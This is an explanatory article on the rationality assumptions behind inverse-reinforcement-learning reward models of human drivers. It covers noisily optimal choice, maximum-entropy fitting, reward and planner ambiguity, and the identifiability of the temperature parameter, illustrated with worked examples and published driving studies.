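# Rationality assumptions in reward models of human drivers: noisy optimality, risk sensitivity and bounded planning

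## What is a reward model of a driver, and why must it assume something about rationality?

A reward model of a driver is a mathematical function that scores ways of driving. The score rises with things drivers seem to want, such as getting ahead, and falls with things they seem to avoid, such as hard braking or passing closely in front of another car. Engineers fit these functions to recorded traffic so that automated cars can predict the people around them and simulated traffic resembles real traffic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that better simulated drivers are needed because popular simulators still move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay old recordings.

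A driver is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic while one car approaches. Going now would save perhaps eight seconds, but it requires uncomfortably brisk acceleration and leaves less room if something goes wrong. Waiting is smooth and safe but takes longer. The driver must therefore trade off progress, comfort and safety. Traffic researchers call this decision gap acceptance. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (2023) defines the term to cover any conflict in which a driver without the right of way must either cross ahead of another vehicle or let it pass first, including motorway lane changes.

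Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Are you sure?*, tested 17 people on this left turn in a driving simulator. At each junction, a truck blocked the view, then drove off to reveal an oncoming car that was 70 or 90 metres away and would arrive in 5.5 or 6.5 seconds. Participants pressed one button for "go" and another for "wait". They were more likely to choose "go" when the car was farther away, and also when it would take longer to arrive.

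At a fixed arrival time, a car that starts 20 metres farther away is travelling faster. It leaves no more time to clear the junction, and a collision with it would be worse. Yet in the fitted regression, the extra 20 metres raised the chance of going about twice as much as an extra second of arrival time did. Perhaps these drivers misjudged time because they relied partly on distance, or perhaps they wanted something that arrival time does not capture. Their choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and the same problem affects every attempt to infer a driver's goals from driving.

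### Features, weights and trajectories

To make the trade exact, researchers cut driving into short time steps. The state at each step consists of the positions and speeds of the driver's car and the cars nearby. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over some stretch of time. A feature is a number computed from the state, such as speed, and a reward weight is the number that fixes how much the feature counts. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

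R = θ·f = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₖfₖ

Here f₁ to fₖ are the features and θ₁ to θₖ are their weights. Adding R over all steps gives the reward of the whole trajectory. Planning is how the driver gets from this reward to an action, by imagining possible trajectories, comparing them and picking one.

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses a typical set of features. Speed represents progress. Three features represent comfort: forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The first safety feature is e raised to minus the time gap, which is the number of seconds the car would need at its present speed to reach the position of the car in front. This feature is about 0.37 at one second, 0.14 at two and 0.05 at three, so the penalty grows quickly as the driver closes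 in. A matching feature covers the car behind, and another marks a collision. The last feature adds up the braking that the driver's move would force on others.

The ratio between two weights in such a reward can be read, with care, as the amount of extra speed that makes up for a given loss of time gap. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) models drivers who cut in ahead of others. Its fitted score for cutting in has a weight of 2.000 on safety and −1.733 on efficiency, while its score for staying in lane has −0.586 on safety and 2.000 on efficiency. Taken literally, efficiency counts against cutting in and safety counts against staying in lane, which is hard to believe as an account of what drivers want. Three of the fitted weights are exactly 2.000, which looks like the upper limit allowed in the fitting. Such weights may predict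 behavior well, but they do not yet describe drivers' priorities.

### Working backwards from driving to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward that best explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward and looks for good actions. In outline, the analyst guesses a set of reward weights, works out how a driver with those weights would drive, compares the result with the recorded driving, and adjusts the weights until the two agree as closely as possible.

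The main alternative is imitation learning, which learns a direct mapping from situations to actions without inferring what the driver wanted. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as generalising better, because a reward can guide planning in situations that were never recorded. If a junction gets a new layout, for example, a planner can apply the old reward weights to the new geometry, while an imitator has no examples to copy. Economists value a parallel method, dynamic discrete choice, for the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how recovered preferences let economists predict the effect of an untried policy, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars.

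The benefit depends on the weights being right. To work out how a driver with those weights would drive, the analyst also needs a choice model, which is an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. This is the rationality assumption. If the driver at the junction takes a small gap, at least four explanations fit.

An analyst who assumes that drivers judge risk correctly and choose the best option would conclude that the driver may care little about safety. In an invented example that ignores comfort, each of the eight seconds saved is worth one point and the true chance of a crash is one in a thousand. Going then beats waiting only if this driver gives a crash a penalty of less than 8,000 points.

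The driver may instead have misjudged the risk. A driver who believed the chance of a crash was one in ten thousand would make the same turn for any crash penalty up to 80,000 points, ten times the earlier limit.

Alternatively, the driver may have looked only two seconds ahead. If the two paths would cross after four seconds, the driver's sum of rewards doesn't include a crash, so we can't infer from the turn how bad the driver thinks a crash would be.

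The driver may instead have reacted late, deciding to go when the gap was 6.5 seconds but moving off a second later, so the recording shows a gap of 5.5 seconds.

### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) state the general form of this problem as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R paired with a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy (a complete rule for what to do in each state). A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every reward and every policy, some planner makes the pair fit, because one can always define a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

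Three of the pairs of reward and planner that fit any driver are absurd. In the first, the driver wants nothing and happens to drive this way. In the second, the driver values each action for its own sake at the moment of taking it. In the third, the driver wants to avoid exactly the actions taken and always picks the worst option. More generally, reversing the sign of the reward and reversing the planner to match leaves the behaviour unchanged. A careful driver with good judgement therefore produces the same recording as one who seeks danger but errs systematically towards safety.

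Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd pairs. They measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair. By that measure the absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit, and the sign-reversed pair is about as simple as the original. A realistic account of a person is long because it has to specify which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Unlike the one-line theorem, this argument depends on the programming language being "reasonable", which they define but cannot derive, and on the claim that realistic accounts are long, which is a conjecture they support with examples.

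This ambiguity between planner and reward is worse than the kinds IRL researchers already knew about. Doubling every weight in the reward leaves the best trajectory unchanged, but this is harmless because the driver's priorities are unchanged too. Watching a driver alone on an empty road reveals nothing about the weight on time gaps, but watching the same driver in traffic solves that problem. More observation does not resolve the ambiguity about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every state could not determine the reward from that knowledge alone.

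Even with this result, an observer who knows the policy can predict every action in that environment. The result also leaves room to infer the reward once the analyst adds assumptions about what counts as sensible planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", say that a few simple ones might be enough, and see "no reason for despair". Measuring reaction times or testing how people judge distance can make one assumption far more credible than another, but treating the measurement as a fact about the planner rather than the reward is itself a normative assumption.

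The theorem also covers every conceivable planner, whereas researchers compare a few specific ones that make different predictions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modeled 47 people playing a highway overtaking task. When they replaced unlimited foresight with limited foresight, the share of actions the model predicted correctly, in episodes not used for fitting, rose from 0.629 to 0.718. This is a reason to prefer the limited-foresight planner for this task, but it doesn't prove that the reward is right, because two models can predict equally well and still imply different rewards.

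### How much a wrong assumption costs

Every choice model is wrong to some degree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether a mostly accurate choice model gives a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error can ruin the result. Both can happen. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small biases in behaviour, designed to do damage, can produce arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under conditions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the choice model, so more accurate models of people help.

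Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong choice model harms reward inference. They gave simulated people known rewards and biases, then inferred the rewards from their behaviour using correct and incorrect choice models. Treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy sometimes gave a worse estimate than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Modelling the right kind of bias helped even when its assumed strength was somewhat wrong.

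They also found that a bias can be informative. In one of their driving scenes, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way however much weight it puts on speed. A short-sighted driver with a high weight on speed starts to pass on the right, which reveals that weight to an observer who knows the driver is short-sighted. The study needed artificial people because nobody can check inferred weights against a real driver's true ones. Studies of real driving rely on indirect tests, mainly how well a fitted model predicts driving it has not seen.

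### The assumptions in use

The simplest choice model is perfect optimality, in which the driver always takes the trajectory with the highest reward. Real drivers vary too much to fit this model, so most work on driving assumes a noisily optimal driver, who picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to β times its reward. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the driver picks the better option, and when β is zero, all options are equally likely.

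Other models change how the driver evaluates risk. Under expected utility, the driver weights the value of each outcome by its true probability. Under cumulative prospect theory (CPT), the driver instead values outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, gives losses extra weight, and distorts probabilities with a weighting function w(p).

Another group of assumptions limits the driver's time and attention. With a short planning horizon, the driver counts only the rewards expected in the next few seconds. With a reaction delay, the driver responds to traffic as it was a moment ago. Under intermittent control, the driver steers or brakes in separate corrections and holds the action in between. In evidence accumulation models, noisy impressions of a gap in traffic build up until they reach a boundary and trigger "go" or "wait", so the time taken to decide becomes part of the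 data.

Finally, the oncoming driver is also making decisions, so the value of turning depends on whether that driver is likely to brake. Quantal response is noisily optimal choice in a game like this one. Several of these assumptions can be combined, and a real driver probably fits more than one.

### Where the evidence comes from

The best-known motorway recordings come from the US government's Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM). The Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007) covers one of its sites, a 640-metre stretch of a Los Angeles freeway that was filmed from a 36-storey building for 45 minutes one morning in June 2005. It gives the position of every vehicle each tenth of a second. Congestion built up during the filming, so the data are suited to studying how drivers follow and merge in dense traffic.

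Recorded trajectories are a poor source of information about comfort unless someone cleans them first. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) explains that acceleration has to be calculated from changes in position, which magnifies small position errors. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) gives an example from the raw data in which one driver appears to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second, and attributes this to processing errors. Huang and colleagues smoothed the tracks and then replaced each with a polynomial curve, because the jerk in the human tracks would otherwise not match that of their computed alternatives. Any weight on jerk learned from such data partly reflects the smoothing.

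The highD recordings are cleaner. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes 16.5 hours of drone footage of 110,000 vehicles, recorded at six sites beside German motorways without the drivers' knowledge. Each vehicle is in view for a median of 13.6 seconds, so the dataset has plenty of information about drivers' general habits but very little for estimating any one driver's reward weights.

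Neither collection has many close calls, so researchers use INTERACTION to study them. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019, *INTERACTION Dataset*) recorded it at roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries, including one junction with a left turn across oncoming traffic. In one near-collision, a car turns left from a stop sign and forces a fast car with the right of way to swerve. The team deliberately chose busy places and rush hours, so the data show how people handle conflict but not how often it arises.

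Overhead recordings show when a car moved but not when its driver decided to move. Simulator experiments can partly address this. Bontje and Zgonnikov used a simulator to present the same four combinations of time and distance repeatedly, and recorded the moment of decision from a button press. The accelerator pedal was a poor substitute because some participants were already pressing it before the oncoming car came into view. But because a simulated crash hurts nobody, the weight on safety estimated in a simulator may be lower than the weight the same person gives it at a real junction.

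## How does the noisily optimal model turn trajectories into reward weights?

The noisily optimal model assigns a probability to the recorded trajectories for any given set of reward weights. The analyst looks for the weights that maximize this probability. The standard method is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

### Where the exponential comes from

Many probability distributions over trajectories can match the average features of a driver's recorded trajectories, such as average speed and average discomfort. Maximum-entropy IRL picks the most random of these distributions, which is the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), where P(ξ) is the probability of trajectory ξ. Without the need to match the averages, entropy would be highest when all trajectories were equally likely. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains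 that this choice avoids any assumption about the driver beyond these averages.

The exponential then follows from calculus. The analyst maximises entropy under two constraints: the model's average features must equal the driver's, and the probabilities must add up to one. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier, a number that says how strongly the constraint pulls on the solution. With θ₁ to θₖ as the multipliers for the k features, setting the derivative for each P(ξ) to zero gives log P(ξ) = θ·f(ξ) + a constant. Hence

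P(ξ) = exp(θ·f(ξ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ξ′))

Here f(ξ) is the trajectory's features summed over its time steps, and Z is the normalising sum over every trajectory ξ′ the driver could have taken from the same starting point. The reward weights are the multipliers that make the averages match. This model is the noisily optimal driver with β fixed at one, so the overall size of the weights also sets how reliably the driver picks the better option.

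For a set of recorded trajectories ξᵢ, the logarithm of their joint probability is

L(θ) = Σᵢ [θ·f(ξᵢ) − log Zᵢ(θ)]

The first term rises when the weights give the recorded trajectory a high reward. The second term lowers the total when the same weights also give high rewards to the alternatives. The derivative of log Z is the average of the features over all alternatives, each counted by its probability, so the gradient of L is

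∇L(θ) = Σᵢ [f(ξᵢ) − Σ P(ξ′) f(ξ′)]

The gradient of L is the observed features minus the expected features. If the driver went faster than the current weights predict, the weight on speed goes up. The analyst repeats the adjustment until the model's average features match the driver's, as the derivation required. L has a single peak when the reward is a weighted sum and the alternatives stay fixed, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

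*Principles of Robot Autonomy* contrasts the maximum-entropy method with maximum-margin methods, which look for weights that make the recorded driving score higher than the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum-margin methods work well when one reward is clearly better than all others. The maximum-entropy method also suits cases where several rewards explain the driving about equally well.

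### A worked example

In an invented example, a driver is behind a slow car and has three options. The reward weights are 2 for progress, −1 for discomfort and −3 for risk.

| Option | Progress | Discomfort | Risk | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.41 |
| Overtake | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.34 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.25 |

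The last column divides each exponential by their sum, 5.40. Averaging the features with these probabilities gives expected features of 0.66, 0.29 and 0.14.

Now the driver overtakes. The gradient is (1.0, 0.5, 0.3) minus the expected features, or about (0.34, 0.21, 0.16). Adding the full gradient to the weights changes them to 2.34, −0.79 and −2.84. The driver now appears to value progress more and to mind discomfort and risk slightly less, and the probability of overtaking rises from 0.34 to 0.40.

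With only this one observation, the adjustments would never end, because the likelihood keeps rising as a larger weight on progress makes overtaking almost certain. Analysts therefore use many observations and subtract a penalty for large weights, typically a small constant times the sum of the squared weights.

### Three ways to handle the sum

The example has three options, but a real driver can vary steering and speed continuously, so no one can list every term of Z. *Diversity in Action* (2020) calls calculating Z the most daunting part of the method. The original algorithm divides the world into discrete states and computes the complete policy for them. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so most driving studies approximate Z instead.

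One approach is to generate a limited number of candidate trajectories from the same starting point and sum over only those. The calculation is then the same as in the example, with perhaps thirty options instead of three.

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid listing alternatives. They approximate the reward around the recorded trajectory by a quadratic function, which turns the sum into an integral with a known solution. This is the Laplace approximation. Let g be the slope of the reward with respect to the driver's d action values, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. The log-likelihood of one trajectory is then

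½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term is zero at a peak of the reward, where the slope is zero, and negative near the peak. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. The fit therefore favours weights under which any small change in steering or speed would have lowered the recorded trajectory's reward.

This approximation assumes only that the driver made the best small adjustments. Levine and Koltun give the example of someone who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. But the approximation ignores distant alternatives. For a driver turning left across traffic, it compares the turn with slightly faster and slower turns but never with waiting. It also needs smooth features, so a collision marker that jumps from zero to one is a poor fit.

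Levine and Koltun tested a version with a more flexible reward on human driving in a simulator. For an aggressive style, the learned reward produced an average speed of 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h in human drives not used for fitting. The match was worse for a tailgating style, where the learned reward produced 97.5 km/h and the human drives averaged 115.3 km/h.

Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023), in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, used the Laplace approximation to fit reward weights to 917 real lane changes from NGSIM and highD. They added features that make a small time gap matter more when the neighbouring car moves unpredictably. On 163 other lane changes, these features lowered the average error by 1% to 14%, depending on the recording. Errors varied much more than that between lane changes, so the evidence for the new features is suggestive at best.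 Because the data contain only completed lane changes, the fitted reward describes how people change lanes but doesn't explain why they chose to do so.

The approximation that seems to need the least computation keeps only the largest term of Z, which belongs to the best trajectory under the current weights. In the example, that trajectory is keeping lane, so an observed overtake gives a gradient of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the correction to the discomfort weight is nearly twice what it should be. If the driver keeps lane, the gradient is zero and the analyst learns nothing, whereas the full sum gives about (−0.06, −0.19, −0.04). The approximation is good only when one trajectory is far better than the rest.

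Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared all three in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, using roundabout traffic from the INTERACTION recordings. They used 113 trajectories of cars driving freely and 233 pairs in which one car merged in front of or behind another, and held back about a third of each for testing. Their sampler first finds collision-free paths and smooths them. It then samples different speeds along each path, separately for "yield" and "pass" when cars merge.

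| Test result | Sampled candidates | Laplace | Single best trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free driving: mean distance from real path (m) | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Free driving: log-likelihood | −239 | −662 | −399 |
| Merging: mean distance from real path (m) | 0.066 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Merging: log-likelihood | −516 | −595 | −802 |
| Fitting time, free driving / merging (minutes) | 6 / 5 | 60 / 90 | 1,800 / 1,260 |

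The likelihoods favour sampling partly because Wu and colleagues scored every method on candidates from their own sampler. The distances are a fairer test. By that measure, sampling is only slightly better than the Laplace approximation in free driving, but it halves the error in merging, where a driver has two distinct options and a local approximation covers only one. Sampling was also more accurate on merges with a different road layout, with an error of 0.072 metres against 0.16 and 0.17. The single-best method was by far the slowest because it has to solve a new optimisation problem every time the weights change.

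The learned weights need more caution. For merging cars, forward acceleration has a weight of 1, deviation from the speed limit 0.102, and closeness to the other car at the crossing point 0.022. These weights are weak evidence that the drivers cared 45 times as much about smooth acceleration as about that closeness. The sampler had already removed paths that led to collisions, so the candidates lacked the most dangerous options, which drivers presumably rejected. The fit also included a penalty that pushes weakly supported weights towards zero.

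### The answer depends on the candidates

Suppose the analyst in the worked example adds a fourth option, an overtake that starts a fraction of a second later and has nearly the same features. Its exponential is also 1.82, so the sum rises to 7.22. The total probability of overtaking rises from 0.34 to 3.64/7.22, or about 0.50, though nothing about the driver has changed.

The inferred weights also shift. If a driver actually overtakes 34% of the time and chooses the other two options at their original frequencies, the old weights with four candidates predict too many overtakes, and the gradient becomes about (−0.09, −0.05, −0.04). Fitting then lowers the weight on progress and makes the driver look more averse to discomfort and risk. To restore the original frequencies, the reward for overtaking has to fall by log 2 (about 0.69) relative to the other options, which is more than its entire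 original value.

Choice theorists call this the duplicates problem. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. Online participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on the left and one on the right, 47.5% of the people who took one of those two paths went left. Another group of 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. The noisily optimal model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, but it was 41%.

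Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each option's exponential by a measure of how many other options have similar features. In the driving example, each overtake would then count half, and the chance of overtaking would return to 0.34. On the grid, this model predicted 47.5%, which the data did not rule out. The experiment was small and did not involve driving, but it is good evidence that people treat near-copies more like one option than several.

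The correction does not always make the inferred reward more stable. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm and inferred their preferences repeatedly, each time with a different random set of candidates. In one task, the correction made inferences from a single demonstration more consistent when the sets had 10 to 100 candidates, but not when they had 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary model was more consistent. They suggest that a few unusual demonstrations with hardly any similar alternatives dominate the ordinary fit, which would make its results consistent but not necessarily accurate.

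Wu and colleagues dealt with the problem by dividing the range of feature values into bins and drawing roughly the same number of samples from each. In free driving, this cut the mean distance from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging, it raised the likelihood of the real trajectories, but the mean distance rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres.

### Huang, Wu and Lv's motorway study

Huang and colleagues applied the sampled-candidate method to individual drivers in 15 minutes of the NGSIM Highway 101 recording. Each candidate lasts five seconds and ends in the present lane or a neighbouring one, at one of eleven speeds from 5 m/s below the present speed to 5 m/s above it, so there are at most 33 candidates. Polynomials describe the motion between start and end. The polynomial for motion along the road is of fourth degree because it has to meet five conditions: position, speed and acceleration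 at the start, and speed and acceleration at the end. The polynomial for sideways motion must also end at a given position, so it is of fifth degree.

A simulation plays out each candidate trajectory and computes the features introduced earlier. Surrounding cars follow their recorded paths until a gap becomes too small. After that, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard car-following formula, controls their speed, and their braking can affect the cars behind them. The team scaled every feature to lie between zero and one.

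The researchers estimated all the weights except the one on collisions, which they fixed at −10 because this made the model more accurate. The study therefore does not estimate how bad its drivers thought a crash would be.

The regular grid of candidates also has the duplicates problem. For a car in a middle lane, 22 of the 33 candidates are lane changes, so a modeled driver with every weight at zero would change lanes in two out of three five-second periods. Real drivers usually stay in lane, so the fitted weights have to correct for the difference, most likely through the penalty on sideways acceleration. Some of the apparent preference for comfort may therefore come from the grid.

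Huang and colleagues studied 100 cars, half of which changed lanes. They cut each car's 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 pieces of five seconds, fitted that driver's own weights to 35 of them and tested on the other 15. For comparison, they fitted one shared set of weights to 150 pieces from 20 cars. Their error measure is the distance between the real car's final position and the nearest endpoint among the model's three most probable candidates.

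On the test pieces, the average error was 2.07 metres with individual weights and 2.68 metres with shared weights. It was 4.50 metres for IDM combined with MOBIL, a formula for deciding when to change lanes, and 4.99 metres for a baseline in which the car kept its speed and direction.

Both comparisons are biased toward the winner. The reward models got the best of three attempts, while the two baselines produced only one trajectory each. In the comparison that favors individual weights, each driver's 50 five-second pieces add up to 250 seconds, far longer than any car was in view, so the pieces must overlap. With a random split, many test pieces share moments with the pieces used to fit that same driver's weights. A test on a later, separate stretch of driving would be much better evidence that drivers differ as much as the figures suggest, though they may well do so.

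Huang and colleagues tested the role of other cars' reactions by repeating the analysis twice, first without the feature for braking forced on others, and then with that feature but with surrounding cars that never react.

| Error in metres | Individual, fitting data | Individual, test data | Shared, fitting data | Shared, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.572 | 2.066 | 2.231 | 2.681 |
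| No feature for braking forced on others | 1.708 | 2.199 | 2.473 | 3.410 |
| Other cars never react | 1.533 | 2.145 | 2.161 | 3.174 |

Leaving out the feature increased every error, which suggests that drivers consider the trouble they cause others. When the other simulated cars never react, the model fits the original data better but does worse in testing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the normalising sum. If the car behind follows its recorded path whatever happens, a candidate that cuts in front of it ends in a simulated crash, and the −10 weight almost removes that candidate from the sum. In real traffic the driver behind would have braked, so cutting in was a real option that the modelled driver rejected.

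The recorded paths also contain information that no driver has in advance. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with forecasts at test time, the error with individual weights rose to 2.32 metres, while the error with shared weights was almost unchanged at 2.72 metres. The advantage of individual weights fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 metres.

These errors are not comparable with the much smaller ones of Wu and colleagues, whose candidate trajectories had to start and end where the recorded one did. Huang and colleagues had to predict where a car on a motorway would be after five seconds. The two studies also address different questions about drivers. Wu and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all drivers, which they describe as an average, so their weights cannot be used to tell whether a cautious merge reflects a cautious driver or a difficult gap.

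### Later work

Some later studies improve the prediction of other cars. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the car-following formula with a neural network that predicts how others will respond to each of 10 to 30 candidate trajectories. On 2,246 urban test scenes from Waymo's recordings, the best of the top three candidates ended 2.78 metres from the real position. A neural network that scored the same kind of candidates without readable weights was almost as good, at 2.91 metres. Errors remained even when the model knew the other cars' true future paths, which the team attributed to the coarse candidates and the simple weighted-sum reward. The team fitted the weights only to the car labelled as self-driving in each scene, because its driving was never aggressive or unsafe,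 so the weights are a poor guide to ordinary drivers.

Other papers compromise between individual and shared weights. *HAD-Gen* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) sorts drivers into aggressive, normal and cautious groups by how much of their time they spend dangerously close to the car in front or closing in on it too fast. It then fits one set of weights per group with the sampled-candidate method. Simulated drivers trained on these rewards reached their goals in 91% of generalisation tests but had a collision rate of 6.9%, far too high for realistic traffic. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates one number per vehicle, an angle that describes how the driver balances personal benefit against benefit to others. Most recordings show a car for only a few seconds, and one number is easier to estimate from them than eight, but the rest of the reward must then be the same for all drivers.

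*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) treats the candidate trajectory closest to the driver's actual motion as the driver's choice. This ensures that the choice is one of the candidates, but any detail in the motion finer than the spacing between candidates is lost before fitting begins.

*GoIRL* (2025) goes back to computing a complete policy. It divides the road scene into a grid and uses repeated approximate calculations to account for the many possible paths across it, so the result does not depend on a short list of candidates. A neural network computes the reward for each cell from the whole traffic scene, and it has no separate weights for safety, comfort and progress that an analyst could read.

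## What does the fitted temperature measure?

The temperature is 1/β. A high temperature ought to mean that a driver chooses erratically, but recorded choices alone cannot reveal it, because the choice formula contains β and the reward weights only as a product:

P(ξ) = exp(βθ·f(ξ)) / Σ exp(βθ·f(ξ′))

The driver in the worked example has weights of 2 on progress, −1 on discomfort and −3 on risk, and β equal to 1. Suppose a second driver has half those weights (1, −0.5 and −1.5) and β equal to 2. The rewards for keeping lane, overtaking and braking are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first driver and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.15 for the second, but multiplying each reward by the driver's β gives the same values. Both drivers therefore choose the three actions with probabilities 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25, and no amount of recorded driving can distinguish them.

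The data do determine the ratios between the weights. In both versions, risk counts 1.5 times as much as progress and three times as much as discomfort. If one driver's fitted weights are all half of another's, the two drivers have the same priorities. We can describe the driver with the smaller weights as choosing more erratically or as caring less about everything, and in this model the two descriptions are equivalent.

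Economists call the formula the logit model and have long known about the problem. Bierlaire, in *Note on the scale parameter*, explains that analysts usually set the scale parameter (their name for β) to one, but that it still exists even when the data cannot identify it. Its value matters when someone applies the model in different conditions. If people choose more erratically in fog, a model fitted in clear weather will predict their choices too confidently, even if their priorities have not changed.

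In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the driver always picks the best option, but each option's reward includes a component that the driver knows and the analyst does not. If these hidden components are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the chance that an option is best is exactly the formula above, with σ equal to 1/β. The fitted temperature can therefore measure either the driver's mistakes or the variation in rewards that the analyst can't see. When β is 1, the hidden component has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so a weight of 2 on progress means that one unit of progress is worth about 1.6 standard deviations of the hidden component.

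### What can fix the scale

The easiest solution is a convention, such as setting β to one, or setting one weight to one and estimating β. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) scales the weight vector to length one, which would make the example's weights 0.53, −0.27 and −0.80, with a β of 3.74. The cut-in study *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* absorbs β into its weights. All these conventions are equally good, and none adds information about the driver.

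However, only one such choice can be made without adding an assumption. Huang and colleagues, in their motorway study, left β at one and also fixed the collision weight at −10. The second restriction assumes that a crash is equally bad for every driver when measured in units of noise. An erratic driver has small fitted weights on everything else, so the same −10 makes that driver look unusually averse to crashes relative to progress and comfort. The usual penalty on large weights also distorts comparisons between drivers, because it pulls the product βθ towards zero and makes drivers with little data look more erratic than they are.

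Economists need another normalisation because adding a constant to every option's reward leaves choices unchanged. They often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that this is far from innocuous when choices have later consequences. Let h be any function of the state and γ the discount factor, which says how much the next step counts relative to the present one. Then the reward

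r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r in the recorded environment, where s′ is the next state. The two rewards can give different predictions once the environment changes, so a wrong anchor could fit the old junction perfectly and still mispredict driving at the rebuilt one. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant. This still doesn't fix the scale, because doubling both the reward and the noise changes nothing in either environment.

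An experimenter who knows the payoffs can calculate β from how often participants choose each action. Suppose participants care only about points and are told that keeping lane earns 0.8, overtaking 0.6 and braking 0.3. If they keep lane 63% of the time and overtake 28% of the time, the natural logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies is about 0.8. Dividing by the 0.2 difference in points gives a β of about 4. The most doubtful assumption is that participants care only about points. Even if they do, their β at a screen may differ from their β on a motorway.

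A third option is to assume that the weights are the same in two situations and only β differs. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe this approach for two groups with the same preferences but different amounts of noise. If the fitted weights are 2, −1 and −3 in clear weather and 1, −0.5 and −1.5 in fog, β in fog is half its clear-weather value. This gives only the ratio of the two βs, but the assumption is partly testable. If the weight on risk had stayed at −3 while the others halved, noise alone could not explain the change. Response times may also help, because hesitation provides information about noise that the final choice does not.

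Driving studies cannot rank people by rationality from their trajectories alone, even by fitting a separate β to each person. No model can separate differences in how randomly people choose (differences in scale) from other reasons why a person's weights might all be large or small, as Hess and Train (2017) point out in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*. They are replying to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, which reports the argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes is really variation in scale, and develops a model that allows for both. Hess and Train say this model is a restricted form of the mixed logit, which already allows for differences in scale because it lets weights vary from person to person and rise and fall together. They also say that the many published claims to have isolated those differences are wrong.

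### What else lowers β

Even after a convention fixes the scale, a low β may mean that the reward is missing a feature rather than that the driver is erratic. Bobu and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot arm carrying a cup. Their reward had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, and they estimated θ and β together. A perfect, computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table produced the right weights and the highest β. A person's slightly clumsy demonstration of the same task also produced the right weights, with a moderately high β.

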